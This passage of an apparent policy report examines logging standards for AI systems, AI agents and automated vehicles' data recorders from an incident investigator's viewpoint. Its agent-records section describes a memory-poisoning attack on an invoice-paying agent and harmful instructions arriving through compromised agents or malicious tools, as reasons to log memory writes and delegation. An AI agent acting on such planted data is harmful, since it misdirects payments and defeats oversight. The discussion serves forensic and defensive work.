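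Monitors are also poor at catching errors the system makes with confidence. For example, a warehouse robot might give a worker crouching in ordinary light a familiar but wrong label. The input isn't unusual, the scanner works and nothing crashes, so only routine logging of inputs and outputs would preserve the mistake. The draft requires a system to log inputs and outputs relevant to detecting events, at a frequency that allows the provider to manage the risk, but a provider could still choose a frequency too low to capture one misread object.

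Human-oversight triggers are relevant to question 5, what people and safeguards did. They would cover an operator who stops the robot or takes over the steering, but are less likely to cover the muted aisle gate, which was not part of the robot. The draft allows entries from external systems, so a warehouse could send gate signals to the same log, but would have to arrange this itself.

According to VDE's summary, an error entry should include the error code, message, severity, impact and state of the system. It should also show which operation failed, whether the system retried or fell back on another method, whether it told the user or passed the problem to someone else, and how it recovered. Such entries would supply many of the retries and fallbacks that Nian and colleagues found missing from agent records. Their example of a blocked email might still be missed, because a policy check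 that stops a draft has worked as intended. A developer might reasonably not classify the block as an error, and the retry would then go unrecorded.

### Storage, access and the information model

According to VDE, only logs that an organisation needs for regulatory or legal purposes should go into long-term storage under ISO/IEC 24970, with secure backups. This keeps costs and privacy risks down, but the organisation must know in advance which logs will matter, and in the case of the hiring tool, nobody suspected discrimination until after the logs were gone.

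Each organisation sets its own "governance scheme", the rules for who may read, write or delete log entries. It must also identify what protection the logs' integrity and confidentiality require. The draft lists tampering checks as something logging "can" include, so a provider could decide that ordinary access controls are enough. Its own administrators could then still alter the log.

Third parties may access the logs only if they hold the necessary permissions and can guarantee secure storage, confidentiality and deletion once they no longer need the data. These conditions are sensible for a contractor who analyses logs for the provider, but they suit accident investigators and courts less well, because both may need to keep evidence for many years after a case closes. A standard cannot override a legal power to demand records, so the conditions should not stop an authority that has this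 power. They may, however, give a company a reason to hesitate when an investigator without it asks the company to share the log voluntarily.

Annex A contains an example information model, which describes the types of data in a log and how they relate to each other. The annex is informative, so nobody has to adopt the model. The draft also allows structured entries, free text and screenshots. The argument for this flexibility is that a screenshot may be the best record of what a user saw, and a medical scanner and a chatbot have little data in common. But the flexibility also makes logs harder to combine. Two hiring tools could both conform to the standard, and an authority comparing them would still have to convert one format into the other and guess whether "score" means the same thing in both.

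### What prEN 18229-1 adds for the AI Act

The European draft uses the broad definition of an event described in the first section, which includes an expected change that does not happen. Its examples include changes in sensor values, accuracy, computing load, security status and data quality. Systems log events according to criteria that the provider sets in advance, so the provider must specify an expected change before a system can log its absence. The warehouse robot could record the missing stop signal only if its software contained a rule such as "expect a signal from the gate within two seconds of approaching an occupied aisle". Without that rule, the missing signal would still be an event under the definition, but the robot would not log it.

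A note in the CEN-CENELEC draft defines traceability, for the purposes of Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct from the automatic logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be sufficient for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

This is more concrete than Article 12 itself, and it improves the answer to question 3. A log can hardly support such a check without identifying the version that was running. But the test is narrow for incident investigation. The retailer used the approved version to score job applications, as the provider intended, so the hiring tool's log could meet the note's definition of traceability without showing why certain postcodes lowered the score. The note also mentions only authorities and providers, not deployers, safety investigators or people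 who suffered harm.

#### Linking the log to the kind of harm

Under the draft, the provider must decide how much traceability a system needs by examining the hazardous situations it has identified, meaning circumstances that expose people, property or the environment to a potential source of harm. A table links characteristics of those situations to extra logging duties. For example, if the harm would be irreversible, the provider must ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

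Providers can use this to work out the "appropriate" retention period, which the Act does not define. If losing a job opportunity counts as irreversible, the March logs in the hiring example would have had to be kept at least until the annual figures came out.

The rule depends on hazardous situations that the provider has identified, so it does little for harm that nobody foresaw. It also requires the provider to estimate how long harm will take to discover, which is hardest for the slow, hidden harms that most need long retention. The provider would probably have to base the estimate on comparable cases, add a margin, and justify the resulting retention period under data-protection law.

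The draft mainly addresses organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but the deployer often holds the logs. The practical solution is for the provider to state the longer retention period in its instructions for use, which the draft covers in a separate clause. Otherwise, an employer could delete the logs after six months even if the provider had correctly calculated a longer period.

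The draft may leave another gap because its definition of harm covers only injury, damage to health and interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts only if it can lead to one of those, but Article 73 of the Act treats serious harm to property or the environment as a serious incident in its own right. A provider that chose which events to log strictly by the draft's definition could have to report an incident that it had not planned to log.

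#### The events to log

The draft groups events according to the purposes in Article 12. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists events that help to analyse hazardous situations, indicate a possible substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after sale or support the deployer's monitoring during use. A table summarises them, and a separate clause requires providers to keep reassessing the selection of events.

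The emphasis on analysing hazardous situations helps investigators. Article 12 requires the logging of events relevant to identifying a risk, which a provider might do with a simple alarm. Analysing the situation that triggered the alarm usually takes more data, such as the input and the state of the system just before the alarm.

Reassessment makes sense because developers know little before a system is in use. But each change in what the system logs makes older and newer records harder to compare. If a hiring tool starts logging rejected applications in June, the number of logged rejections will jump that month even if the tool behaves the same way. Providers can avoid this confusion by recording the logging settings alongside the software version.

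For remote biometric identification, the draft has a clause for each field that Article 12 lists. It defines a period of "operational use" as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people. A station camera that compares faces with a watchlist around the clock might therefore have one start time and no end time for weeks. An investigator would learn almost nothing from those two fields about when the system examined a particular traveller, and would need the time of the individual match.

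### IEEE 7001 and ISO/IEC 42001

IEEE 7001 is already published, unlike the two logging drafts. Its draft version requires the reasons behind high-level decisions only at levels 4 and 5 of its 0-to-5 scale for accident investigators.

This grading lets a buyer or regulator specify a result. A hospital could require level 4 for a delivery robot and level 2 for a floor cleaner, and would know that only the delivery robot has to record its reasons. A buyer can't do this by citing ISO/IEC 24970, because two systems with very different logs can both conform to it. However, someone still has to choose the level, and a manufacturer that chooses its own has a reason to stop at the cheapest one that customers accept.

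ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for organisations rather than products. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026), the European edition of March 2026, covers how an organisation that provides or uses AI should establish, maintain and improve its management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures. A control in Annex A requires the organisation to decide at which stages of a system's life it will keep event logs, and to keep them at least while the system is in use.

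A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore weak evidence of what any particular log contains. Suppose the provider of the hiring tool decides to log only the time of each login and any software crash, documents that decision, assigns someone to review it every year and follows its own procedure. A certification auditor could find nothing wrong, even though the log would contain no scores or applications. The standard also lets organisations leave out Annex A controls if they justify the omission, and a certificate may cover only part of a company's activities.

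Certification still has some value because it shows that somebody in the organisation is responsible for deciding about logs, which makes it less likely that a product team overlooked logging. A regulator could reasonably treat the certificate as a reason to expect a log and then examine the log itself.

### Records of AI agents

The general logging drafts suit a system that receives an input and produces an output. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps between the two, and the harm may come from a combination of steps that are ordinary on their own. For example, an agent could read a confidential file and later send an email that contains it.

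Researchers, companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 included auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, while it runs and afterwards. Developers should build logs that record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, results and reasoning, including rejected plans. Deployers should adapt the logging to their setting and protect the logs from alteration. When several agents work together, the operator of the software that coordinates them should keep the combined record coherent.

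The division of responsibility is the most useful part, because records that cross company boundaries otherwise tend to have no owner. However, the principle is voluntary guidance. The participants also saw regulators converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. That view is too optimistic for the EU, where Article 12 requires automatic logs but not tamper-evidence or a complete chain.

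#### The fields proposed in *Beyond Predictable Paths*

Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to work out what a report on an attack against an agent should contain. They propose 17 fields in three groups:

- **The agent and its path:** messages, reasoning text, the origin and version of external data, everything the agent read or wrote, the autonomy its design allowed and the autonomy it actually exercised.
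- **Its capabilities:** trust boundaries, available tools, the tools it used with their arguments and responses, actions on the operating system, the agent's identity, the chain of delegation and authentication tokens.
- **Its parts:** the planned arrangement of agents, the agents that actually ran, the protocols that coordinated them and the messages between them.

Several fields come in pairs, one for what the design allowed and one for what happened, which helps investigators locate the failure. Suppose an agent made a payment without asking for approval. A record of the payment alone would not show whether the design required approval. If it did, investigators should look for a broken safeguard or a user who switched it off. If it did not, the safeguard was missing from the start.

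The chain of delegation matters for a similar reason. An agent may act with its user's permissions or under its own identity, and it may pass part of a task to another agent. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the harmful instruction could have come from the person who started the task, a compromised agent further down the chain, a malicious tool or faulty communication between agents. None of the texts on AI systems in general covers question 4 (who was in control and with what authority) in such detail.

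The proposal differs most from ordinary logging in how it treats memory. For example, an agent that pays a company's invoices might read a forged document in January and save a false bank account for a supplier in its long-term memory. In September, it might receive a genuine invoice and send the money to that account. The September log would show a normal invoice, look-up and payment. The evidence of the attack would be in the January entry, which a company that keeps logs for six months would have deleted in July. Pustozerova and colleagues warn about this kind of slow compromise, and note that Article 12 prescribes no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation.

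They also describe a "semantic gap" between what a computer records and what an investigator needs. A log may show where on a web page an agent clicked, when the investigator needs to know that it clicked "approve". If the page has since changed, the coordinates may be useless. Recording the button's label along with its position would solve the simple cases.

The list includes versions for tools but has no separate field for the version of the AI model, which investigators would obviously need after an incident. It also includes authentication tokens, which is risky because anyone who steals the log may be able to use those that are still valid. An identifier or a hash of the token would often serve the same purpose. Pustozerova and colleagues based the list on expert judgement and did not test whether investigators could explain real incidents with these 17 fields, or whether a shorter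 list would be enough.

What an organisation should log is a separate question from what it should disclose. A full record may contain trade secrets and personal data, and an attacker might even provoke an incident so that a mandatory report reveals them. An organisation could restrict access to the detailed evidence and publish only broad categories. It is still undecided which fields should be mandatory and how long before and after an incident the log should extend.

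EU law would rarely require such a report. Article 73 applies when an incident causes one of the listed harms, so it doesn't cover a hijacked agent that has not yet caused any. Portail Qualité lists an international standard under development, ISO/IEC 25870, on the data elements for reporting AI incidents. Agent-specific fields would fit naturally in that standard, though it may not focus mainly on agents.

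#### Telemetry conventions and security controls

Many developers will probably take their log format from the monitoring software they already use. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, has been drafting conventions for AI agents. The draft conventions have separate entries for running an agent, calling a model and using a tool. Each entry has a start and end time and a link to the step that caused it, so investigators can see the sequence of events in a consistent form.

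In the 2025 versions, still under development, the entries could include the model's name and the number of tokens (fragments of text) it read and wrote. They excluded prompts and replies unless the operator chose to include them. This default protects privacy and saves storage, but it creates the same problem as in Nian and colleagues' database example. An operator who wants an audit record has to change the setting before an incident occurs.

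SP 800-53, the long-established catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, specifies what audit records should contain. Each record should establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source and outcome, and the identities involved. By mid-2026 NIST was planning reports that adapt its controls to AI, including multi-agent systems. The existing list already covers much of questions 2 and 4, but it was not written for agents and does not include the reasoning or retrieved documents that led to an action.

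### Status and coverage

The table separates published standards from drafts and guidance as of early December 2026. The numbers refer to the investigator's seven questions: 1 input, 2 action and time, 3 version and settings, 4 control and authority, 5 people and safeguards, 6 reason, 7 integrity. A question counts as addressed if the text deals with it at all, even if it leaves the details to the provider.

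| Text | Status | Questions addressed |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Published standard | 6, from level 4 of the draft's scale for investigators |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published standard for organisations | None directly; requires a decision on when to log |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Published security controls; AI versions planned | 2, 4, 7 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft; publication unconfirmed | 1, 2, 5, 7 |
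| prEN 18229-1 | Draft; public enquiry opened in May 2026 | 1, 2, 3, 7; also 5 for biometric identification |
| OpenTelemetry agent conventions | In development in 2025 | 2, part of 3; 1 only if the operator turns it on |
| Singapore auditability principle | Guidance, 2026 | 1, 2, 6, 7 |
| Pustozerova and colleagues | Research proposal, 2026 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7; part of 3 and 5 |

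## Rules for data recorders in automated vehicles

The general AI standards mostly let the provider choose what to log, but vehicle regulators list the events and fields to record, and sometimes the number of measurements per second. Car crash investigators depend on these lists because the AI Act's logging duties do not apply directly to motor vehicles.

Cars may carry two kinds of recorder. An event data recorder (EDR) stores a few seconds of motion and restraint data around a crash, and the EU has required one in every new car since July 2024. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records when automated driving was active and what the driving system did around defined events.

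### Why a crash recorder cannot show who was driving

*UN Regulation No 160* (2021) sets the international rules for event data recorders (EDRs) in cars and vans. It comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum where governments negotiate vehicle rules. The EU's Official Journal reprinted the text under the number 2021/1215, which makes it look like a separate EU regulation.

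An event data recorder continually overwrites a temporary buffer and saves the contents when there are signs of a crash. The trigger can be a change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, the firing of an air bag or other single-use restraint, or the activation of a device that protects pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet. The memory must hold at least three events. The data do not include sound or video.

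Regulation 160 is meant to help people understand crashes and judge safety equipment, and its entries are designed around a human driver. The brake entry shows whether someone pressed the pedal, and the throttle entry shows how far someone pressed the accelerator. The steering entry is the angle of the wheel, which either a person or an automated system can turn. If the car slowed while nobody pressed the brake pedal, the cause may have been an automated driving system, an ordinary emergency-braking feature, or the driver of an electric car lifting a foot off the accelerator.

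An EDR may also record nothing when a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, as Chen and Hynd (2025) point out in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a report from the British transport research company TRL. Simple arithmetic supports this. An 1,800 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h loses only about 2 km/h from the impact. Full braking at the same moment takes off roughly another 5 km/h in 150 milliseconds, so the total stays below the trigger threshold. Activation of a pedestrian-protection device can also trigger recording, but only if the car has one.

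Governments could require EDRs to record who was driving. They are negotiating entries on driver assistance for the next version of Regulation 160, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN documents on vehicle rules. But in February 2026 the UN group on recorders put off deciding what an EDR should store in a fully automated vehicle, because the DSSAD might already cover it.

### From motorway driving to driverless shuttles

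According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving*, the DSSAD was originally meant to record interactions between driver and system around a safety-critical event, with particular attention to liability. UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, was the first international rule to require a DSSAD. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on a motorway but a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over. The DSSAD stores a flag with a date, time and reason whenever the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. It also flags collisions and serious failures.

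Suppose a car driving itself on a motorway issues a takeover request at 14:10:05. The driver grabs the wheel at 14:10:11, and the car hits a barrier at 14:10:12. The event data recorder (EDR) would show a sharp steering movement just before the impact, which looks like a driver's mistake. The Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) would show that the system had been driving until about a second before the impact, and that the takeover request came about six seconds before the driver took the wheel.

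Regulation 157 requires timestamps only to the whole second, so the last two entries in this example could be almost simultaneous or almost two seconds apart. At 30 metres per second, the driver might have had practically no distance in which to steer, or nearly 60 metres.

Chen and Hynd write that a record of the system being in control would establish that the manufacturer is legally liable. In Great Britain, liability would fall on the "authorised self-driving entity", the company that answers for how the vehicle drives. Inferring liability from control alone seems wrong, since a system can be in control when another driver runs into the car from behind. The Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) can show whether the system or a person was driving, but fault also depends on what other road users did.

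The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) extended the approach to vehicles that need no driver. It applies to vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and to automated valet parking. It lists 17 occurrences to record while the automated driving system is active:

- **Control:** the system switches on or off, sends a request to a remote operator, or receives a request or input from one.
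- **Danger:** emergency operation starts or ends, the vehicle detects a collision, or the EDR triggers.
- **Stopping and failure:** the system starts a manoeuvre to stop safely, the vehicle reaches a stable stop, or the system or vehicle fails.
- **Lane changes:** the vehicle starts, finishes or aborts a lane change, or starts or finishes an intentional lane crossing.

Each entry must include the date, the time, the GPS position and, where appropriate, the reason. An investigator must also be able to identify which software version was present, a requirement that provides a better answer to question 3 than anything in the AI Act. The recorder has to store most lane-change entries only if they fall within the 30 seconds before an emergency, a collision, an EDR trigger or an aborted lane change, so there may be no record of routine lane changes.

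Question 4, who was in control, is easier to answer for these vehicles than for those on a motorway. A vehicle with both manual and automated modes may switch between them only at a standstill, and the remote operator may assist but not drive. The operator's instructions can still matter a great deal, but the regulation requires only a flag for the operator's input and does not expressly require its content. An investigator might learn that an operator sent an instruction at 09:15:20 without learning what it was.

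The data must survive standard crash tests and remain readable through the standard diagnostic port, even without the vehicle's main power supply. Manufacturers must protect the data against manipulation but may choose the method. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest, subject to any legal retention period.

A footnote recommends space for 2,500 timestamps to cover six months of use, which is about 14 a day. A taxi that switched the system on and off for each of 20 daily trips would record 40 timestamps a day and fill the memory in about nine weeks, even if nothing unusual happened. The recommended capacity may therefore suit private cars much better than the busy commercial vehicles that the regulation mainly covers.

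*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) did not change these recording rules, but it will probably make them relevant to more people. Before the amendment, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type per year in the EU. The amendment supports lifting that limit, starting with valet parking.

### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, including EU members, Japan and the United Kingdom. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 has similar content but belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, vehicles must have a data storage system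 for automated driving (DSSAD) so that safety-relevant data are available for oversight.

Regulation 185 can enter into force no earlier than the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of the text on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the agreement object within six months. UN News had expected it to enter into force in about a month, which was too early.

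#### Events and detailed recordings

The DSSAD rules are in Annex 8 of Regulation 185 and Annex 6 of the GTR. They grew out of a guidance document that the forum endorsed in 2025, and they combine two kinds of record. The first is a list of time-stamped events, as in the earlier regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, which summarises the April 2026 version of the guidance, these include:

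- activation and deactivation of an automated driving feature;
- leaving the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions (such as roads, weather and speeds) that the manufacturer designed the feature for;
- fallback responses, in which the system hands over to a person or brings the vehicle to a safer state, usually a stop.

The second kind is time-series data, which are closely spaced measurements taken around a triggering event such as a collision. They cover the vehicle's motion and information from its sensors. In February 2026 the recorder group agreed on a definition of "detected objects", meaning the road users and obstacles that the system recognised.

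Images are probably the biggest addition for investigators. An April 2026 correction to the draft of Regulation 185, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), made visual images mandatory from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it. An amendment to the GTR proposed in May contained the same interval. The forum's working party on automated vehicles then adopted revised amendments to both texts. Those for Regulation 185 went into the final June version and included changes to its data-recording rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

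With both images and detected objects, an investigator can compare what was on the road with what the system recognised. A cyclist who is visible in the images but missing from the object list points to a perception failure. If the cyclist is in both, the investigator should look at how the system predicted the cyclist's path or planned its own. The seven seconds recorded after the event show whether the vehicle stayed still or drove on with someone underneath it.

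At 20 metres per second, seven seconds of images cover the last 140 metres before a crash. That is enough for most sudden conflicts but not for mistakes that start earlier. If a remote assistant sent the vehicle down a closed road a minute before the crash, the images would show only the final seven seconds.

Recordings may be harder to interpret in vehicles that use a single AI model for the whole task, from camera input to steering, because such a model need not produce a separate list of objects. Japan warned in October 2026 that these "end-to-end" systems make it harder to reproduce a vehicle's behaviour and find the root cause of an accident, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It proposed identifying the issues first and amending the rules later. Until the rules are amended, investigators may be less able to answer question 6, why the system chose an action, for the newest vehicles than for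 older ones.

#### Storage, security and access

According to Chen and Hynd, the UN also expects data to be kept for a defined period, protected against tampering and misuse, and made available to authorised parties securely and in a standard format. Expectations about access are the least settled. In May 2026 the recorder group was still planning guidance on what "readily accessible" means.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, complained that the draft GTR gave access to "authorized entities" without defining them or the legal process they must follow. This gap is partly a result of writing one text for many countries, each with its own rules on searches and evidence. The Alliance also objected to making some data, including locations, available through the vehicle's infotainment screen. This objection is strong because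 a thief, or an abusive partner with access to the car, could use a location history on the screen, and an investigator does not need it there.

| | EDR under UN Regulation 160 | DSSAD under EU Regulation 2022/1426 | DSSAD under UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it records | Sudden change of speed, air bag or pedestrian protection | 17 listed occurrences | Listed events, with detailed data around a triggering event |
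| Whether automation was on | Not shown | Shown | Shown |
| Date and time | Excluded | Included | Included for listed events |
| Images | Excluded | Not required | Seven seconds before and after |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Forum adopted both in June; Regulation 185 not yet in force |

### Keeping date, place and driver out of EDR data

Regulation 160 excludes the vehicle identification number, location, driver information, and the date and time of the crash from event data recorder (EDR) data. EU Regulation 2019/2144 similarly requires EDR data to be anonymous and bars the recorder from storing anything that identifies the individual vehicle or its owner.

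The rule protects drivers from being tracked through a compulsory device. Someone with thousands of EDR files could study how hard people brake before a crash, but could not easily find out where a particular person had been. This also makes the files easier to share with researchers.

An investigator who takes the file directly from a wrecked car usually knows where and when the crash happened, so it matters little that the file doesn't record this. They may still have to work out which of three stored events was the crash. The EDR counts how many times the car has been switched on and stores the count with each event and at the download, so the event with the count closest to the download's is usually the right one.

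The lack of clock time is a bigger problem when investigators have to match an EDR file with other evidence. Traffic lights, phone records and security cameras all use clock time, but an EDR only measures time from the start of the crash. To learn whether the light was red when the car began to brake, an investigator has to find a moment that appears in both the EDR file and the other record, such as the impact on a security video. Researchers with a large set of anonymous EDR files also cannot tell from the files alone whether crashes became more common after a software update or whether they cluster at one junction.

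Under the European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles, a download from the event data recorder (EDR) includes flags from the 30 seconds before the EDR trigger, which show whether the automated driving system was active. The download replaces each date and time with the number of seconds before the trigger, but the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) keeps the trigger's date, time and GPS position. An investigator with legal access to both records can therefore work out when the EDR data was recorded, while a researcher with only the EDR file cannot. Ordinary cars have no DSSAD, so investigators cannot date their EDR data this way.

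### Two samples per second or ten

Recorders take readings at intervals. At a sampling rate of 2 hertz (Hz), or two readings per second, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres between readings. At 10 Hz it travels 2 metres. If the driver starts to brake between two readings, the investigator can identify the interval but not the exact moment.

| | 2 Hz | 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Time between readings | 0.5 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
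| Distance at 20 metres per second | 10 metres | 2 metres |
| Loss of speed under hard braking (8 m/s²) | 4 metres per second | 0.8 metres per second |
| Rotation in a spin of 60 degrees per second | 30 degrees | 6 degrees |

The time between readings matters even more for automated driving, because computers can react faster than people. The European Commission's formula for avoidable collisions assumes that a driverless vehicle starts emergency braking within 0.1 seconds. With readings half a second apart, an investigator could not tell whether a vehicle took 0.1 seconds or 0.4 seconds to start braking.

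Regulators want data recorded at 10 Hz (ten times per second) so that they can reconstruct accidents more accurately, while manufacturers object to the burden of implementing it. In September 2026, BASt, Germany's federal road research institute, argued for recording yaw rate, the speed at which a car rotates around its vertical axis, at 10 Hz. According to GlobalAutoRegs, BASt said these recordings would show when a car became unstable and whether its stability control intervened properly.

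Storage space is a weak argument against the higher rate, because five seconds of one measurement takes only 50 values instead of 10. The main costs are more likely to come from redesigning and retesting the electronics, since the recorder has to collect all the readings and save them while a crash is damaging the car. These costs could justify a longer transition period, but they do not seem large enough to justify staying at 2 Hz permanently.

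The recorder group's notes from March 2026 list a sampling rate of 10 Hz as adopted. But GlobalAutoRegs reports that governments and industry still disagreed about sampling rates at the June meeting, and that the figures remained in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark text that is not agreed.

Requiring a higher sampling rate could also lead to less data being recorded. Regulation 160 does not require a measurement if the car has no sensor that can supply it in the prescribed format, which includes the sampling rate. A manufacturer whose sensor delivers five readings per second has to record at 2 Hz now, but might be allowed to record nothing if the rule changes to 10 Hz. In September, the Netherlands proposed that under Regulation 169, the equivalent for heavy vehicles, the manufacturer would record what the sensor can supply and report the limitation. The same change would make sense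 for cars.

### Near misses and time to collision

If detailed recording starts only when a vehicle crashes, it leaves out cases in which the vehicle nearly hit someone. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so they could reveal a fault before it kills anyone. In January 2025, the United Kingdom submitted a paper on recording near misses, and Chen and Hynd include them among the events that DSSAD data should explain.

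The European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, the time left before two road users would collide if neither changed speed. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from a stationary queue, has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. The DSSAD would save detailed data whenever this time fell below a threshold, even if the car then stopped in time.

But ordinary driving also produces low values. For example, a car entering a bend may briefly point at a parked lorry that it will easily miss. Calculating the likely paths of both vehicles helps, but the trigger then depends on the same kind of prediction that may have gone wrong. OICA and CLEPA, the international associations of carmakers and of automotive suppliers, responded to the proposal in a position paper in October 2025. By December the Commission had submitted several further versions, according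 to a document list on GlobalAutoRegs.

The Commission later tested such measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large US study that put recording equipment in volunteers' cars. It scored how well each measure separated crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883. Time to collision scored 0.832, which roughly means that it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 83% of the time.

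This is useful for spotting trends across a fleet but less useful for a trigger, because normal driving is much more common than danger. If a trigger fired wrongly in only 1% of minutes, a taxi that drove ten hours a day would store six false alarms daily and more than 1,000 in six months.

Negotiators have left the recording of near misses to a second phase of work, planned for 2026 to 2028. In March 2026 the recorder group concluded that it first had to clarify what counts as a near miss and how recording one would improve safety. Until then, the first vehicles under the new rules may keep no detailed record of their near misses. A simpler trigger could cover some of them in the meantime. For example, the EU regulation already requires driverless vehicles to flag the start of emergency operation, and the DSSAD could save images at the same moment.

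### How much to store, and whether it should survive a fire

The objection to false alarms is partly about the volume of data. If each of a car's six cameras saves ten 200-kilobyte images per second, the 14 seconds around one event take up about 170 megabytes. The taxi's 1,000 false alarms would need 170 gigabytes. A robotaxi company can easily afford this, but the cost would be noticeable in a cheap family car. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation counts data management for the DSSAD among the main costs of the GTR, and points out that, according to the GTR's preamble, cost figures are lacking.

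If a recorder replaces its oldest recordings when the memory is full, a trigger that fires too often may also erase the recording of a real crash before anyone asks for it. This risk is a better reason to make triggers accurate than the price of memory.

The same problem came up for lorries and buses. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) argues that the existing EDR triggers for these vehicles, such as sudden deceleration, are unreliable signs of a crash. A deceleration trigger would fire too often for a system that has to keep detailed data for several months. The associations prefer a detected collision as the trigger, together with either an optional restraint-system trigger or a new independent one.

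Their criticism is fair, but the alternative depends heavily on how well the vehicle detects collisions. A 20-tonne lorry that hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h slows by less than 0.2 km/h. If its cameras also miss the pedestrian, the DSSAD may save nothing when the images would matter most. Letting police or the operator order the vehicle to save its recent data after an accident would help, as long as the data were still in the buffer.

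By February 2026, the recorder group had not decided whether to require fire-resistant storage. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles require the data to survive an impact and a loss of power, but they do not mention fire. The case for protection is that the worst crashes are the most likely to end in a fire, which can destroy the only copy of the data. The case against is that every vehicle would have to carry a heavier and more expensive recorder because of a small number of fires. Sending the event flags to a server immediately after a crash would be cheaper and would preserve at least the sequence of events. However, the connection might fail, and the manufacturer would probably control the server copy.

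### The United States: crash reports without a required recorder

US federal law does not require an event data recorder (EDR) in ordinary cars or a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) in automated ones. If a manufacturer fits an EDR, as nearly all do, federal rules prescribe what it records. In December 2024 the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), extended the required pre-crash recording from 5 seconds at 2 Hz to 20 seconds at 10 Hz. The rule as issued set September 2027 as the main compliance date. The US requirement weakens manufacturers' case against a 10 Hz requirement in UN rules, since many of them sell cars both in the US and in countries that apply those rules.

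GTR 26 does not change US law by itself. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country that has signed the agreement is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of a new GTR, and must notify the forum if it decides it cannot. In July 2026 NHTSA instead began updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include a chapter on data capture and reporting. Comments are open until 31 July 2027, so a binding federal rule on DSSADs seems unlikely soon.

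In the US, NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving systems or "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises. The order applies if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so companies cannot leave out cases where it switched off just before impact. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or injure a pedestrian. They must report minor crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000.

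In 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to approve another three years of this reporting. The agency said its changes to the order reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information. It had received fourteen comments on an earlier notice in March.

A report under the order is a form that the company fills in, so it cannot replace a recording. NHTSA learns from the report that a crash happened and then has a reason to ask for the data, but the order does not require the company to fit a recorder that would have stored them. Robotaxi companies usually record far more than any regulation requires because they need the data to improve their software. The order's lack of a recorder requirement matters more for a future privately owned car whose manufacturer has less reason to keep everything.

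Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, wants the reports to add whether the vehicle had left its operational design domain, whether a relevant system failed, whether the system requested help or began a safe stop, and whether a remote worker was involved. A DSSAD would supply most of this information automatically. Consumer Reports also asks for the number of miles driven with the system on. Without the mileage, nobody can tell whether a company with 50 reported crashes is more dangerous than one with 10 or just drives more miles.

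To avoid duplication, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants any reporting under the GTR to use the thresholds in the Standing General Order. It objects that the GTR's category of injuries needing "medical attention" could include an injury treated with a bandage bought at a pharmacy. It also fears that safety analyses and DSSAD data will be used as evidence in US lawsuits, where each side can demand a wide range of documents from the other. The Alliance still urged the United States to vote for the GTR.

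Using the same thresholds would be reasonable if the form also included the context that Consumer Reports asks for. The litigation argument is weaker for the recordings themselves. A company may have a good reason to protect its engineers' frank discussion of a fault, but a recording of what the car did is often the only independent evidence an injured person can get.

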